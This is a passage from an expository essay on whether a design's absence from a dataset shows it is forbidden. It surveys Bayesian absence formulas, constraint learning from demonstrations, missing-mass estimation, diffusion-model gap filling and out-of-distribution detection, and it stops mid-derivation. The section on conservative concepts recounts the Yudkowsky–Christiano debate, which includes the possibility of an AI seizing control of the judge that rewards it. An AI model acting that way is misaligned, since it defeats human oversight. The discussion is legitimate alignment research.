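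P(forbidden | no sightings) = q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − r)ⁿ).

Suppose a kind of design has a 10% prior probability (q) of being forbidden, and it is missing from a dataset of 1,000 examples (n). If the kind would make up 0.5% of examples when permitted (r = 0.005), it would be missing less than 1% of the time, so its absence raises the probability that it is forbidden to about 94%. If r is 0.00001, a permitted kind would be missing 99% of the time, so the probability stays at about 10%.

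What matters is roughly r × n, the number of sightings to expect if the kind is permitted. Starting from 10%, the results are:

| Expected sightings if permitted | Chance of seeing none | Probability that the kind is forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 10% |
| 1 | 37% | 23% |
| 3 | 5% | 69% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 94% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 99.96% |

*When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (Hsu, Horng and colleagues, 2017) applies the same reasoning to events that people never observe. Such an event may be possible but not have happened yet, or it may never happen. The paper's Bayesian analysis predicts that an absence should count for more the less probable it was. This assumes that the reasoner has some idea of that probability, which for the batteries means knowing r as well as n.

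The catalogue does not supply r. An engineer who is unsure of it can average over the possibilities, but this limits what she can learn about whether the kind is forbidden. If she thinks r is equally likely to be 0.005 or zero, the 1,000 entries raise her probability that it is forbidden from 10% to only 18%, and a million more would leave it there. The entries rule out that the kind is permitted and often tried, but it could still be permitted and never tried.

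She may also overestimate n. If the 1,000 batteries come from 20 companies that each chose a chemistry once and kept it, there were 20 opportunities rather than 1,000. With r at 0.005, the probability that the kind is forbidden is then 11%, not 94%.

A reasonable value for r usually has to come from outside the catalogue. Patents and research papers may show how many firms knew about a chemistry, and sales of similar chemistries may show how quickly firms adopt a good idea. Assuming a constant recording rate, as Elkan and Noto do, would also give a value for r, but an unrealistic one for chemistry D.

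### Dangerous or just unprofitable

Even when a design's absence strongly suggests that something deterred people, it may not show what deterred them. Suppose the engineer starts with a 10% probability that a missing chemistry is dangerous, a 20% probability that it is safe but unprofitable, and a 70% probability that it is safe and profitable, with r = 0.005. Nobody would sell it in either of the first two cases. After 1,000 opportunities in which the chemistry never appears, the probability that it is safe and profitable falls to about 1.5%. The probability that it is dangerous rises to 33%, and the probability that it is safe but unprofitable rises to 66%.

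The engineer can now be 98% sure that firms had a reason to avoid the chemistry, but unprofitability is still twice as likely as danger. More entries of the same kind cannot change that ratio, so they cannot raise the probability of danger above one third. If prices fall or a customer is willing to pay more, a program that treats every commercial failure as forbidden will exclude designs that have become worth building.

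### Why a smaller set can fit better

Some methods get r from an assumption about how the examples arose. If each example is drawn uniformly at random from the permitted set, its probability is 1/2 when the set has two chemistries and 1/3 when it has three. A list containing only A's and B's fits both {A, B} and {A, B, C}, but each entry multiplies the odds in favour of {A, B} by 3/2, so ten entries favour it by about 58 to 1.

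This is the *size principle*. Among the sets that contain all the examples, each new example makes the smaller sets more probable relative to the larger ones. Here the size principle is the absence formula with r = 1/3, because each draw would have a one-third chance of being C if C were permitted.

*How do people learn from negative evidence?* (Voorspoels, Navarro and colleagues, 2015) calls this kind of selection *strong sampling*. In *weak sampling*, somebody picks an item without regard to whether it has the property of interest, and then checks. A firm might test A and B because its suppliers stock the ingredients, and find that both are safe. That result is equally probable whether or not C is also safe, so it does not favor the smaller set {A, B} over {A, B, C}.

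Their experiments show that people's conclusions also depend on how they think the examples were chosen. In one problem, people learn that Mozart's music produces a certain brain wave and that Metallica's does not. The fact about Metallica makes them more confident that Bach's music produces the wave, presumably because it suggests that classical music is the relevant category. In the third experiment, this type of effect persisted when participants believed that a helpful person had chosen the facts, but vanished when they were convinced the facts were a random sample. Similarly, a design's absence is stronger evidence that it was ruled out in a handbook whose author chose examples to mark the limits of safe practice than in a list of designs that happened to sell.

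The battery catalogue is not a set of equally likely draws from the permitted chemistries. If A and B were equally likely, a split as uneven as 700 to 300 would almost never occur. If the chemistries can have unequal probabilities, a permitted C could have a share of a third or one in 100,000, so the engineer again needs to know r.

### What an ideal learner can predict

Linguists have long debated whether children could learn a language from correct sentences alone. In *‘Ideal learning’ of natural language*, Chater and Vitányi prove a strong positive result for an idealised learner. The learner considers every computer program that could have generated the text it has seen so far. It uses all these programs to predict the next word, giving a program of k bits a weight of 2⁻ᵏ so that shorter programs count more.

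If the shortest program for the process that generates the speech is K bits long, that program has a weight of at least 2⁻ᴷ, so the learner's probability for any record is at least 2⁻ᴷ times the true probability. The learner's total expected loss, compared with someone who knows the true process, is therefore at most K bits. Each time the learner gives a probability Δ to words that cannot come next, it adds at least log₂(1/(1 − Δ)) bits to its expected loss. The total probability it gives to impossible words is therefore at most about 0.69K on average, however long the record becomes. If K is 1,000 bits, the learner should guess an impossible word fewer than 700 times.

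The learner can thus abandon a grammar that is too permissive, which Gold's learner often cannot do. Chater and Vitányi attribute part of the difference to Gold's adversary, who may order the examples misleadingly. An adversary could hold back "goed" until the learner has heard "went" a billion times. Without such an adversary, a learner can conclude that "goed" is wrong, because people would have said it by now if it were a normal past tense.

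The theorem assumes that the speech contains no errors and comes from a process that a computer could simulate with a source of randomness. The ideal learner has unlimited data and makes calculations that no computer can carry out exactly. Chater and Vitányi leave open how well a realistic approximation would do.

For designs, the main limitation is the theorem's definition of a mistake. A word is "impossible" if it has zero probability of coming next in the record. Applied to the catalogue, the theorem implies that the learner will almost stop predicting C and D, because neither ever appears. The learner would predict the next entry very well in both the fire world and the neglect world without finding out which one it was in.

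Treating absence as evidence is less of a problem for language, because usage largely determines what is correct. If no English speaker ever says "goed", that is a good reason to say it isn't standard English. Whether a battery design is dangerous, however, doesn't depend on whether anyone builds it.

### Better options that nobody took

Researchers who teach robots by demonstration can often calculate r because they know what the demonstrator was trying to do. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) start from the observation that if a skilled driver wants the shortest route but takes a longer one, something must have made the shorter route unacceptable.

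The same reasoning applies to batteries if designers always choose the cheapest permitted option. Suppose every firm builds chemistry A for a group of customers who care only about cost. Chemistry F, a new example, is safe but expensive.

| Chemistry | Cost per unit of storage | Conclusion if designers compared all four | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Permitted | Permitted |
| C | $80 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
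| D | $90 | Forbidden | Permitted |
| F | $130 | Unknown | Permitted |

C is cheaper than A, so designers would have chosen it if they could. The engineer can therefore correctly conclude that C was ruled out, even without a report of a fire. F remains unclassified because designers would have chosen A whether or not F was permitted. The conclusion that D was ruled out is wrong because designers never considered D. If the engineer knows this, she should remove D from the comparison, which leaves D unclassified too.

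Chou and colleagues tested the method on a five-by-five grid containing a U-shaped forbidden region. Each of the 25 squares could be safe or unsafe, so there were about 34 million (2²⁵) possible unsafe sets. Four demonstrated routes showed that certain squares were safe, leaving 256 possibilities. Adding the shorter routes that the demonstrator had not taken cut this to three. No further demonstration could separate those three, because no task had a shorter route passing through only one of the two squares still in doubt.

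A rejected route shows only that at least one of its squares is unsafe. Similarly, if a cheaper cell differs from A in its electrolyte, casing and separator (the layer that keeps the electrodes apart), its absence suggests that at least one of the three changes is forbidden but doesn't show which one. Chou and colleagues narrow this down by looking for improvements that change only one point of a route.

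The method must also allow for imperfect choices. When people steered a simulated car, Chou and colleagues treated routes costing less than 90% of the demonstrated one as certainly unsafe. For routes closer in cost, they steadily lowered the probability of being unsafe, reaching zero at equal cost. By this rule, C, at $80, still counts as forbidden, but D, at $90, is only on the borderline.

### Turning goals into probabilities

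*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) replaces the perfect demonstrator with one who usually chooses well. The probability of a route is proportional to eʳᵉʷᵃʳᵈ, so higher-reward routes are more likely. If the routes excluded by a proposed ban have a total probability r without the ban, the ban divides the probability of every other route by 1 − r. A set of N demonstrations that all avoid the banned routes then becomes 1/(1 − r)ᴺ times as probable. This is the same factor as in the absence formula, except that r now comes from the demonstrator's known goal.

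In a simulation on a nine-by-nine grid, agents travelled from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right and preferred short routes. From 100 demonstrations, the method found several of the real constraints. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because agents heading right would almost never make that move even if it were allowed.

The answer also depends on which bans the method may consider. Scobee and Sastry note that if any combination of squares and moves may be forbidden, forbidding everything that nobody demonstrated always gives the best fit. They avoid this by adding one simple ban at a time and stopping when further bans improve the fit too little.

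They then applied the method to recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle. They learned how people normally choose a route from walks through the same space without the obstacle. The method detected the obstacle, but it missed some blocked squares and marked three open ones as blocked.

Designers sometimes leave a similar before-and-after record. If C made up a sixth of new batteries until a certain year and then disappeared, an engineer can set r at about 1/6. If the engineer initially put the probability that C had become forbidden at 10%, thirty later batteries without C would raise it to 96%, provided that nothing else had changed, such as the price of C's ingredients. This does not help with a chemistry that has never been on the market.

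### How much of the goal must be known

The absence of a design is more reliable evidence that it was ruled out when the examples serve varied goals. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a kitchen robot that should never break plates, whether it is making toast or washing up. A constraint learned from a single task may forbid everything the expert didn't do, rather than just what is unsafe. When the expert demonstrates many tasks, they visit more of the safe situations, which leaves fewer for the robot to rule out by mistake.

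Kim and colleagues also show that the demonstrations determine everything about the constraint except its scale if there are as many suitably different experts as combinations of situation and action, and the constraint holds each expert back. A nine-by-nine grid with eight moves per square would need 648 experts. They regard recovering the exact constraint as unrealistic for most problems and aim instead for behaviour that is about as safe as the expert's and at least as successful. They see no clear way to choose between two possible constraints that differ only in situations the expert never visits.

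Designers' goals are usually less clear than a robot's. They may care about cost, weight, reputation and what their factory can already make, and an outsider who leaves out one of these will mistake a preference for a ban. Researchers have partly relaxed the assumption that the goal is fully known. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (2020) allows the weights in the cost formula to be unknown, but the formula's general form must still be known. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) allows for several types of expert. It groups them by behaviour, estimates what each group wants, and looks for constraints that all the groups share.

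Different sets of constraints may still explain the same demonstrations. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) describes the usual remedy as looking for the smallest set of constraints that makes the demonstrations most probable. This preference is reasonable, but it tends to leave out any ban that the experts had no reason to test.

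### Improvements that nobody has thought of

*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, October 2026) presents a method that needs no examples of unsafe behaviour. The method learns from expert demonstrations how a robot's actions affect its movements. It then makes small changes to the demonstrated behaviour that would earn a higher reward, and treats the results as artificial examples of forbidden behaviour. In simulated robot tasks, it learned constraints more accurately than earlier methods that also used fixed datasets. The main version assumes that the reward is known and that no small permitted change could improve on the experts' behaviour.

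That assumption is often fair for a robot repeating a routine movement, but it is a poor one for invention. Applied to batteries, the method would take an existing cell, work out a cheaper variant, and label the variant forbidden because nobody sells it. The label would be right if designers had tried the variant and rejected it, but if nobody had thought of it, the method would have ruled out the kind of improvement people use generative design to find.

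Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person considered. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts after noticing its flashy packaging, but never notices a cheaper, larger packet in the same shop. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

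In small simulated worlds, they found that such errors often did no harm, with a median loss of zero for every type of mismatch they tested. The largest losses came when only the robot knew about the best option and the person also had options the robot didn't know about. An engineer studying a catalogue may well be in that position, since she can list chemistries the designers never considered, and they may have considered others she cannot name.

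### A vase that nobody broke

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) shows how to infer what people want without seeing any of their actions. In one example, a robot enters a room where Alice has been living and sees an unbroken vase in the middle of the floor. Someone who didn't care about vases would probably have knocked it over by now, so Alice probably walks around it on purpose. The robot should do the same, even if she never mentions it.

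The absence formula applies here too. Suppose a careless person has a 5% chance of breaking the vase on each walk across the room, and a careful person never breaks it. After 60 walks, the vase would survive a careless person about 5% of the time. If a robot starts out thinking Alice is equally likely to be careful or careless, and finds the vase intact after 60 walks, it should be about 96% sure that she is careful. Shah and colleagues' method does a more detailed version of this calculation, adding up the probabilities of all the ways Alice could have left the room as it is.

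The method failed when the vase was far from any route Alice would take. A careless person wouldn't have broken it either, so its survival was almost no evidence of care, and the robot broke it on the way to its own destination. The robot did better when it was not given Alice's starting position. Its inference then included the possibility that she had come from the other side of the room, past the vase, so the vase's survival counted as evidence of care. The robot therefore avoided the vase, even though Alice had never had a chance to break it.

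Assuming too long a history affects some conclusions more than others. In one test, Alice had put two apples in a basket. When the robot assumed that she had spent far longer in the garden than she had, it concluded that she didn't much want apples, since she could have picked many more. Its conclusions about things to avoid, such as breaking vases, remained mostly correct. The equivalent mistake with a catalogue is to overestimate n and infer too much from a short list of designs.

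Shah and colleagues assume that the robot knows how its surroundings behave and which features matter. If it didn't know how its surroundings behave, it could hardly distinguish what people had caused from what would have happened anyway.

Their approach suggests a way to judge inherited features, such as the performance counters in an existing processor core. Suppose engineers have revised the core 20 times, and each revision had a 30% chance of removing a counter that nobody needed. An unneeded counter would have had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving, so a counter's survival would be strong evidence that someone relies on it. It would not be evidence of this if the engineers had copied that part of the core each time without looking at it.

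Some needs leave no such evidence. Shah and colleagues point out that people want the atmosphere to contain oxygen, but their method would not infer this preference because human action did not put the oxygen there. They expect this to matter little for household robots and perhaps more for highly capable AI systems. People have never had to reject a design that would strip the oxygen from the air, because nobody has known how to make one. For any design that past engineers could not have made, r is zero, so a machine that can produce such designs cannot learn which ones to avoid from the fact that those engineers never made them.

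## What do generative models do where they have no examples?

A generative model assigns every design a probability, which may be zero. Where the catalogue has no entries, that probability depends mostly on the model's inductive bias. One model may fill a gap with blends of nearby examples and another may leave it almost empty, but neither outcome depends on whether the missing designs are safe.

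### What training rewards

Many generative models learn by *maximum likelihood*. Training adjusts the model's distribution q to make the recorded examples as probable as possible, usually by maximising the average of log q(x) over the examples. For the battery catalogue, this average is

0.7 log q(A) + 0.3 log q(B).

The average doesn't include q(C) or q(D). They affect it only because the four probabilities must add up to 1, so any probability the model gives to C or D must come from A and B. If C and D have a total probability of ε, the model does best by splitting the rest 7 to 3 between A and B. Even then, the average is lower by log(1/(1 − ε)) than if C and D had none. The reduction is the same whether all of ε goes to C, which catches fire, or to D, which doesn't.

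A model that gives C a probability of 0.1% makes the whole catalogue of 1,000 records only about 2.7 times less probable than a model that gives C zero probability, so the catalogue is weak evidence against the first model. But if an engineer draws 100,000 designs from that model, about 100 of them will be C batteries.

Statisticians often deliberately give unseen outcomes a little probability, a practice called smoothing. *The Missing Mass Problem* (2011) traces it back to Laplace, who in 1814 added one to every count. For the four chemistries, the counts become 701, 301, 1 and 1, so C and D each get a probability of 1/1,004. The total probability of the missing chemistries depends on how many the engineer lists. If she lists 20 instead of two, it becomes 20/1,022, or about 2%.

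### Estimating how much is missing

Alan Turing and Irving J. Good worked out a better estimate of this total at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. The *Good–Turing estimate* is the number of kinds that appear exactly once, divided by the number of records. If 200 of 1,000 recorded designs are each the only one of their kind, the next design has about a 20% chance of being a new kind.

This is because 200 of the 1,000 records are the only one of their kind, so a record picked at random has a 20% chance of being a kind that does not appear among the other 999. If all the records are independent draws from the same distribution, the next record has almost the same chance of being a kind that does not appear among the 1,000 before it.

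*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the worst-case expected squared error in estimating the missing share from n records is between 0.6080/n and 0.6179/n. With 1,000 records, the typical error is at most about 2.5 percentage points. The estimate is less dependable when the missing share is tiny. According to *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018), the ratio of the estimate to the true share does not always approach 1 as records accumulate.

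*Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) describes how biologists use such estimates to decide how many more genomes to sequence. They want to know how likely a new sample is to contain a genetic variant they have not yet seen, and the method estimates that probability. It is much less useful to an engineer who wants to know which unseen designs are permitted. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) notes that existing results cover only the total probability of everything unseen, and investigates ways to bound the probability of each unseen outcome.

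Even a perfect list of those probabilities would give only the product e(x)a(x) for each design. If every recorded design is permitted, the 20% consists entirely of permitted designs that people were going to build and record, with no contribution from forbidden designs or designs that nobody tries. In the battery catalogue, no chemistry appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero in both the fire world and the neglect world.

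The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind. If the engineer sorts the same 1,000 batteries by exact measurements instead of chemistry, every battery may be unique, and the estimate would then rise from zero to 100%.

### How diffusion models fill gaps

*Diffusion models* are now a standard way to generate images and, increasingly, designs. During training, a program adds random noise to each example in small steps until nothing recognisable remains, and a neural network learns to reverse the steps. To make something new, the network starts from pure noise and gradually removes it. At each step it estimates the *score*, the slope of the logarithm of the probability density, which points towards regions where examples are more concentrated.

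Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, trained a diffusion model on 50,000 numbers from three narrow clusters, centred on 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. A number such as 1.5 is ten standard deviations from the nearest centre, so it would essentially never occur in the data. When they drew 100 million numbers from the model, some fell in the gaps between clusters. They call this *mode interpolation*, where a mode is a region in which examples cluster.

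The cause appears to be that neural networks learn smooth functions. The true score points down towards 1 just below 1.5 and up towards 2 just above it. For these clusters, it changes from about −190 at 1.49 to about +190 at 1.51. The network learned a gentler slope, so some numbers that started near the middle never reached a cluster. When Aithal and colleagues replaced the network's score with the true one, the numbers in the gaps disappeared.

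They also found fewer such numbers when they used more training examples, more cleaning steps, or clusters further apart. After they moved the third cluster from 3 to 4, far fewer numbers fell between it and the second. In a test with 25 clusters on a square grid, the model filled gaps only between nearest neighbours. So the same training method can fill one gap and leave another nearly empty, depending on the distance between the examples on either side.

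Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, derived a formula for the least density that a diffusion model can give to a point outside the data. At distance δ from a region dense with examples, the density is at least

C exp(−Sδ − Lδ²/2),

where C is the model's lowest density at the edge of that region, S is the largest size of the score, and L is the fastest rate at which the score changes. If C = 1, S = 2 and L = 4, the minimum at a distance of 0.5 is about 0.22. If the score can change ten times as fast (L = 40), it falls to about 0.0025. The formula contains a distance and some measures of smoothness, but nothing about permission. Two missing designs at the same distance have the same minimum, even if one of them catches fire.

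### Impossible shapes and illegal chessboards

The same thing happens with images, where the blends are less obvious. Aithal and colleagues made 5,000 simple pictures with three columns. The first could contain a triangle, the second a square and the third a pentagon, each with a 50% chance, so no picture had two of the same shape. About 5% of the trained model's pictures did. The network blended examples in its internal description of the picture, not in the pixels, and in that description a picture with two squares lay between pictures with a square in one place and pictures with a square in another. A model trained on 5,000 photographs of hands similarly produced hands with extra or missing fingers.

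Bhosale and colleagues used chess, where software can check the rules. They trained models only on legal boards, using 190,000 images out of at least 10⁴⁴ possible legal positions. A diffusion model that worked directly on pixels produced illegal boards 71% of the time, compared with about 12% for one that worked on compressed images. The difference came from how the models represented the images, which is part of their inductive bias.

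A training penalty on overly smooth scores reduced these rates to 56% and 9%. *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (2025) starts from the same diagnosis and also tries to sharpen the score between clusters.

Other kinds of model have similar trouble. In *Beyond Statistical Similarity*, Regenwetter, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) tested two on a two-dimensional design space in which a forbidden band separates two permitted regions. A variational autoencoder, which learns to compress designs into a few numbers and rebuild them, produced permitted designs 71% of the time. A generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains one network to make designs and a second to tell them from real ones, did so 83% of the time.

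Because the researchers knew the rules in these tests, it is easy to treat every filled gap as a mistake. Bhosale and colleagues define a *hallucination* as an output x where the data distribution has almost no density. By that definition, a battery of chemistry D is a hallucination even though it is safe. In their chess test, however, a legal position missing from the training images counts as a success, because the software checks positions against the rules of chess rather than the training data.

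Blending can also be useful. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) cites earlier work in which people steered a diffusion model towards wanted combinations of attributes that its training data lacked. Some of Cadena and Merlo's blended stellarators also met the constraints.

Aithal and colleagues filtered out many of the blends. During part of the cleaning process, the network's guess at the finished picture varied more for impossible pictures than for ordinary ones. A filter based on this removed 95% of the impossible shape pictures and kept 95% of the rest. For hands, the figures were 80% and 81%. The filter would be less useful to a battery designer, because an unstable guess is a sign that a design falls between the examples, and a good new design might fall there too.

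Errors can build up if people train new models on the output of old ones. In the experiment with shapes, the share of impossible pictures grew rapidly from one generation of models to the next. Bhosale and colleagues got the opposite result with pictures of playing cards, because a program checked every generated card and added only the valid ones to the next training set. They also used their smoothness penalty, and the error rate fell from 8% to 1% over six rounds. The program added information about which cards are valid, which was missing from the original examples.

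### Why low density is a poor alarm

An engineer might hope to use a model's density as an alarm by treating any design in a sparse region as suspicious. But as the earlier example of casing thickness showed, density depends on how she describes the designs. If z = f(x) is another way of writing the same measurement x, and f is smooth and reversible, the new density is

p(z) = p(x) / |f′(x)|.

Switching from millimetres to the natural logarithm of the thickness raised the density for 4 mm casings from 0.2 to 0.8 but left it at 0.4 for 1 mm casings. The thicker casings therefore went from having the lower density to having the higher one.

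The probabilities are the same on both scales. The densities differ because density is probability divided by width, and the same range has a different width on each scale. About 4% of batteries have a casing between 3.9 and 4.1 mm thick. That range is 0.2 mm wide, so the density is 0.2 per mm. On the logarithmic scale, the same range is only about 0.05 wide, so the density is 0.8.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, for almost any score assigned to designs, there is a reversible description in which the density equals that score. Changing the description could therefore reverse the entire ranking of designs from most to least normal. If the engineer replaces each thickness with its percentile, the density is the same everywhere and no battery looks unusual.

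Fixing the overall distribution in advance doesn't help either. Le Lan and Dinh show that, with two or more measurements, one can exchange the densities of a normal point and an abnormal one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. They assume the model has learned the true density perfectly, so none of this comes from poor training.

An image that is almost entirely black, with a few white pixels, illustrates the problem. Most people would call the white pixels abnormal, but their density is at least as high as that of the black pixels, which are spread over about 1,000 times as large a volume of slightly different shades. The only pixels with a low density are a particular dark grey that is hard to tell from black.

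One remedy is to divide the density of normal designs by the density of abnormal ones. A change of description affects both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. However, this requires an assumption about how the abnormal designs are distributed. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that ordinary density is the best possible detector if the abnormal cases are spread uniformly. This supports using density alone, but whether the cases are uniform depends on the description. Faults spread evenly over thicknesses are not spread evenly over their logarithms, and the two assumptions rank the 1 mm and 4 mm casings in opposite orders.

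Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, show that a better model of normal data can be worse at detecting abnormal data. Suppose normal and abnormal measurements follow bell curves with standard deviation 1, centred on 0 and 2 respectively. A correct model of the normal data gives a random abnormal measurement a lower density than a random normal one about 86% of the time. A wrong model, centred far below 0, does so about 92% of the time, because it gives higher values a lower density. The wrong model does better only because the abnormal measurements happen to be higher, which the normal data could not have revealed.

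### Tests with photographs

Researchers first met this problem in practice with images. The best-known early study, *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), found that models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave a higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers than to the kind of pictures they had learned from. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* (2025) calls this a major setback for using low density to detect *out-of-distribution* inputs, which come from a different source than the training data.

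Researchers then proposed many repairs. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists methods that compare two likelihoods, correct for image complexity, or check whether an image's likelihood is typical, not just high. It argues that these methods discard information by basing each decision on one or a few numbers. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) reports the common explanation that likelihood mostly reflects fine visual detail, which different image collections share, rather than what a picture shows. Its method uses a reversible model to turn each input back into noise, then checks whether the result looks like ordinary random noise. Järve and colleagues measure density in the internal features of an image classifier instead of in pixels.

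Recent work has therefore largely moved away from raw likelihood, but larger and newer models have not removed the difficulty. Li and colleagues found that a Diffusion Transformer, a modern type of image generator, could fail badly at recognising unfamiliar images. In another of their tests, a statistical model became steadily better at detecting unfamiliar inputs as it was made to fit its training data less well.

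They also tried giving a classifier an extra category for "anything else". They trained it on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra category. It correctly put bottles and cans in that category, but it often failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups.

### When unfamiliar designs are detectable

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, asked when any method could learn to detect unfamiliar examples. The learner trains only on familiar examples, then is tested on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar ones in unknown proportions. To succeed, it must come close to the best available rule as the number of training examples increases.

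They prove that this is impossible if the unfamiliar examples can have any distribution, except for a learner with no real choice of rule. The reason is that unfamiliar examples can overlap with familiar ones. If unfamiliar batteries look exactly like familiar ones, the best rule is to accept everything when most batteries are familiar and reject everything when most are not. The learner cannot work out the proportion from the training data.

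Even when overlap is ruled out, the task remains impossible if the learner's rules have a finite VC dimension, some rule accepts infinitely many designs, and every design is rejected by at least one rule. In ordinary learning from both positive and negative examples, a finite VC dimension is what makes success possible.

A learner can still succeed if the number of possible designs is finite, the familiar and unfamiliar distributions do not overlap, and it can use practically any rule. If there are finitely many possible familiar distributions, success requires that each has a single rule that is close to the best both for that distribution and for every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany it. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*,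 consider the earlier theory too pessimistic, since detection works reasonably well in practice. They show that several impossibility results no longer hold if the number of examples needed may vary from case to case.

Even complete success would not help much with the battery catalogue. There are only four chemistries, so a learner can satisfy the favourable conditions by accepting A and B and rejecting everything else. It would correctly report that C and D are both unfamiliar, but that would not distinguish a forbidden chemistry from an unexplored one.

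### Similarity is the wrong target for design

Engineers took many of their generative models from image research, along with the habit of judging a model by how closely its output resembles the data. Regenwetter and colleagues argue in *Beyond Statistical Similarity* that this standard works much better for pictures of faces than for machines. A picture of a face only has to look convincing, but a convincing drawing of a pump may show a pump that doesn't work.

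In one example, two bicycle frames look almost identical, and most measures of distance would rate them the closest pair among thousands. But one has a break in its structure, and under the same load one frame bends more than 100 times as much as the other. Similarity to the training data still has some value, because it keeps a model trained on centrifugal pumps from producing nonsense or a different type of pump, but it doesn't make the pumps new, functional or good.

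Regenwetter and colleagues then compared three GANs on a dataset of about 4,000 valid bicycle frames and 300 invalid ones, with 37 measurements per frame and ten structural targets. The first model was trained only to imitate the valid frames. The second was also trained for variety and good performance. The third added the specific targets and a classifier to steer it away from invalid frames. The first model matched the dataset best but had the worst performance on every measure. The third had the best performance and satisfied the constraints far more often, although its frames were further from the original distribution. It also used performance figures and invalid frames, which a plain catalogue leaves out.

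Similarity is even harder to interpret when novelty is also a goal. The distance from a generated design to the nearest existing one is a common measure of both realism (smaller is better) and novelty (larger is better). Regenwetter and colleagues imagine a dataset that contains only heavy mountain bikes and light road bikes. If someone asks for a light bike and the model generates a light mountain bike, the design may be a useful invention, or its frame may break on rough descents. We can't tell which from the dataset, because it contains no light mountain bikes.

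## Is it enough to stay close to what has already been built?

A designer who cannot tell chemistry C, which catches fire, from chemistry D, which is safe but untried, could avoid both and propose only batteries much like those in the catalogue. The designer would lose D, but would no longer need to know why a battery is missing from the catalogue. For this to be worth doing, someone has to define "much like", and the program has to find better batteries within that limit.

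### Narrow concepts and safe burritos

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI alignment, proposed this kind of caution in Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*. Suppose a person says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and that 4, 14 and 28 do not. The simplest rule that fits is "all odd numbers", which also admits −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" is almost as simple and admits only nine numbers, and "prime numbers from 3 to 19" admits seven. A list of the four examples is narrower still, but it admits nothing new. Yudkowsky wants a rule that is simple and admits as little as possible. Requiring simplicity keeps the rule from shrinking to the examples themselves, which is what happens to the closure rule when every set is a candidate.

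His main illustration is the *burrito problem*, getting a powerful AI system to make a burrito that is safe to eat. People show the system five burritos and five other things. If none of the other things contains botulinum toxin, the simplest rule separating the two groups need not exclude it. Adding a poisoned burrito as a negative example might teach the system to avoid botulinum, but not ricin or radioactive iodine. A narrow rule could exclude all three without anyone having to think of each poison in advance, because none of the five good burritos contains any of them. The rule has to describe the burritos themselves, since a poisoned one can look the same in a photograph.

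Yudkowsky would apply the same caution to methods. To make a burrito, a conservative system would buy ingredients and cook them, as people usually do, rather than build microscopic machines to assemble it. If an unusual step seemed much better, the system could flag it for a person to check. He admits that a powerful search for the best item in a narrow category may find one of the few dangerous items left in it, so the definition of "conservative" would need to be free of loopholes.

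Paul Christiano (2016) objected in a comment that the narrow concept is unnecessary in the cases where he sees any hope. He had no hope that a system would extend people's idea of a burrito to new cases as they intend. He saw some hope if "burrito" means whatever a judge would accept, where the judge is a process people can actually run. In that case, he argued, if "definitely a burrito" is easy to learn, a system rewarded by the judge will learn it anyway, because making definite burritos reliably earns the reward.

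Yudkowsky replied that defining a good judge might be much harder than generalising cautiously from samples. He also asked whether the system could seize control of the judge's output, or use a poison unknown to the judge's makers. Christiano thought the judge probably needs to be only modestly more powerful than the system, though he wasn't certain. If the judge checks 1% of the burritos and spends 50 times as much effort on each one as the system spent making it, checking takes half as much effort in total as production.

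For batteries, the judge could be a test laboratory. It would distinguish C from D, but only by adding evidence that the catalogue lacks. Conservatism is meant for the dangers that such a judge would miss.

### Measuring how unnatural a design is

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found a way to put a number on this kind of caution. Taylor (2015), in *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, compares two probability distributions. The natural distribution b gives the probability that the usual process would produce each design. The new distribution f gives the probability that the system will produce it. The *bits of unnaturalness* of f are

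k = log₂ max f(x)/b(x),

where the maximum is over all designs x. In the battery catalogue, b is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. If a factory can make only B, f(B) is 1, which is about 3.3 times b(B), so k is about 1.7.

Let c(x) be the harm that design x does, which is never negative. By the definition of k, f(x) is at most 2ᵏ b(x) for every design. Multiplying both sides by c(x) and adding up over all designs gives

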